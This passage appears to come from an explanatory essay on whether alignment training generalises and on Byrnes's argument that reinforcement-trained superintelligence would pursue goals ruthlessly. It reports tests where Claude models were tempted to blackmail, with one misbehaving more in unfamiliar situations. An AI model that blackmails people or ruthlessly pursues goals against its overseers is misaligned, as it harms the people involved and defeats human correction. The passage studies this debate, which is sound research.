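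OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a similar idea by training a model on documents about aligned AI partway through its development, but the results were less encouraging. The training affected the model's behaviour in situations similar to those it was trained on, but the effect weakened as the situations became less similar. On realistic conversation and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends on details that nobody fully understands.

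Anthropic's researchers have mixed views. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on temptations like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods.

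Poor generalisation matters a great deal for the sharp left turn, because an AI that discovers new options will keep encountering situations its training didn't cover. But generalising poorly isn't the same as being ruthless. When character training fails to carry over, a language model seems to fall back on imitating what it has read. The resulting behaviour is sometimes bad, but it is rarely the single-minded pursuit of a goal that Byrnes predicts.

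### What would surprise Byrnes?

Byrnes can accept all this evidence because he expects superintelligence to be a different kind of AI. He says that inferring its behaviour from language models because both are AI is like inferring a human's behaviour from a frogfish's because both are animals. One reader complained that Byrnes is worrying about something he has made up. Byrnes thinks language models are basically safe as far as human extinction is concerned, although he doesn't dismiss the risk entirely. He would rather work on the AIs he expects to be dangerous.

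The other half of Byrnes's either/or is easier to test, because it concerns language models that have changed. Kutasov and colleagues note that companies have greatly increased the amount and variety of reinforcement learning that rewards results. If this tends to make models ruthless, they should start to show it. But Anthropic's models behaved better on most tests between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is only weak evidence against Byrnes, because Anthropic also improved its safety training over the same period.

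In February 2026, a commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate and models still weren't ruthless. Byrnes described three results that might confuse him, which he said was weaker than changing his mind. He would "maybe" be confused if reinforcement learning led to results that the pretrained model had essentially no chance of producing, however cleverly anyone sampled its answers. He would "probably" be confused if a model still wasn't ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from random weights using only reinforcement learning, and got one that wasn't ruthless.

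The 2026 proofs might be results of the first kind. To find out, researchers would have to test the models from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same computing power and access to Lean. If those models could also find proofs, Byrnes would have good support for his claim that pretraining supplies nearly all the ability. If they couldn't, the good behaviour of today's models would become stronger evidence against him, because reinforcement learning would have taken them well beyond imitation without making them ruthless. The experiment that would surprise him most is less likely to happen, because companies have little reason to give up pretraining while it works so well.
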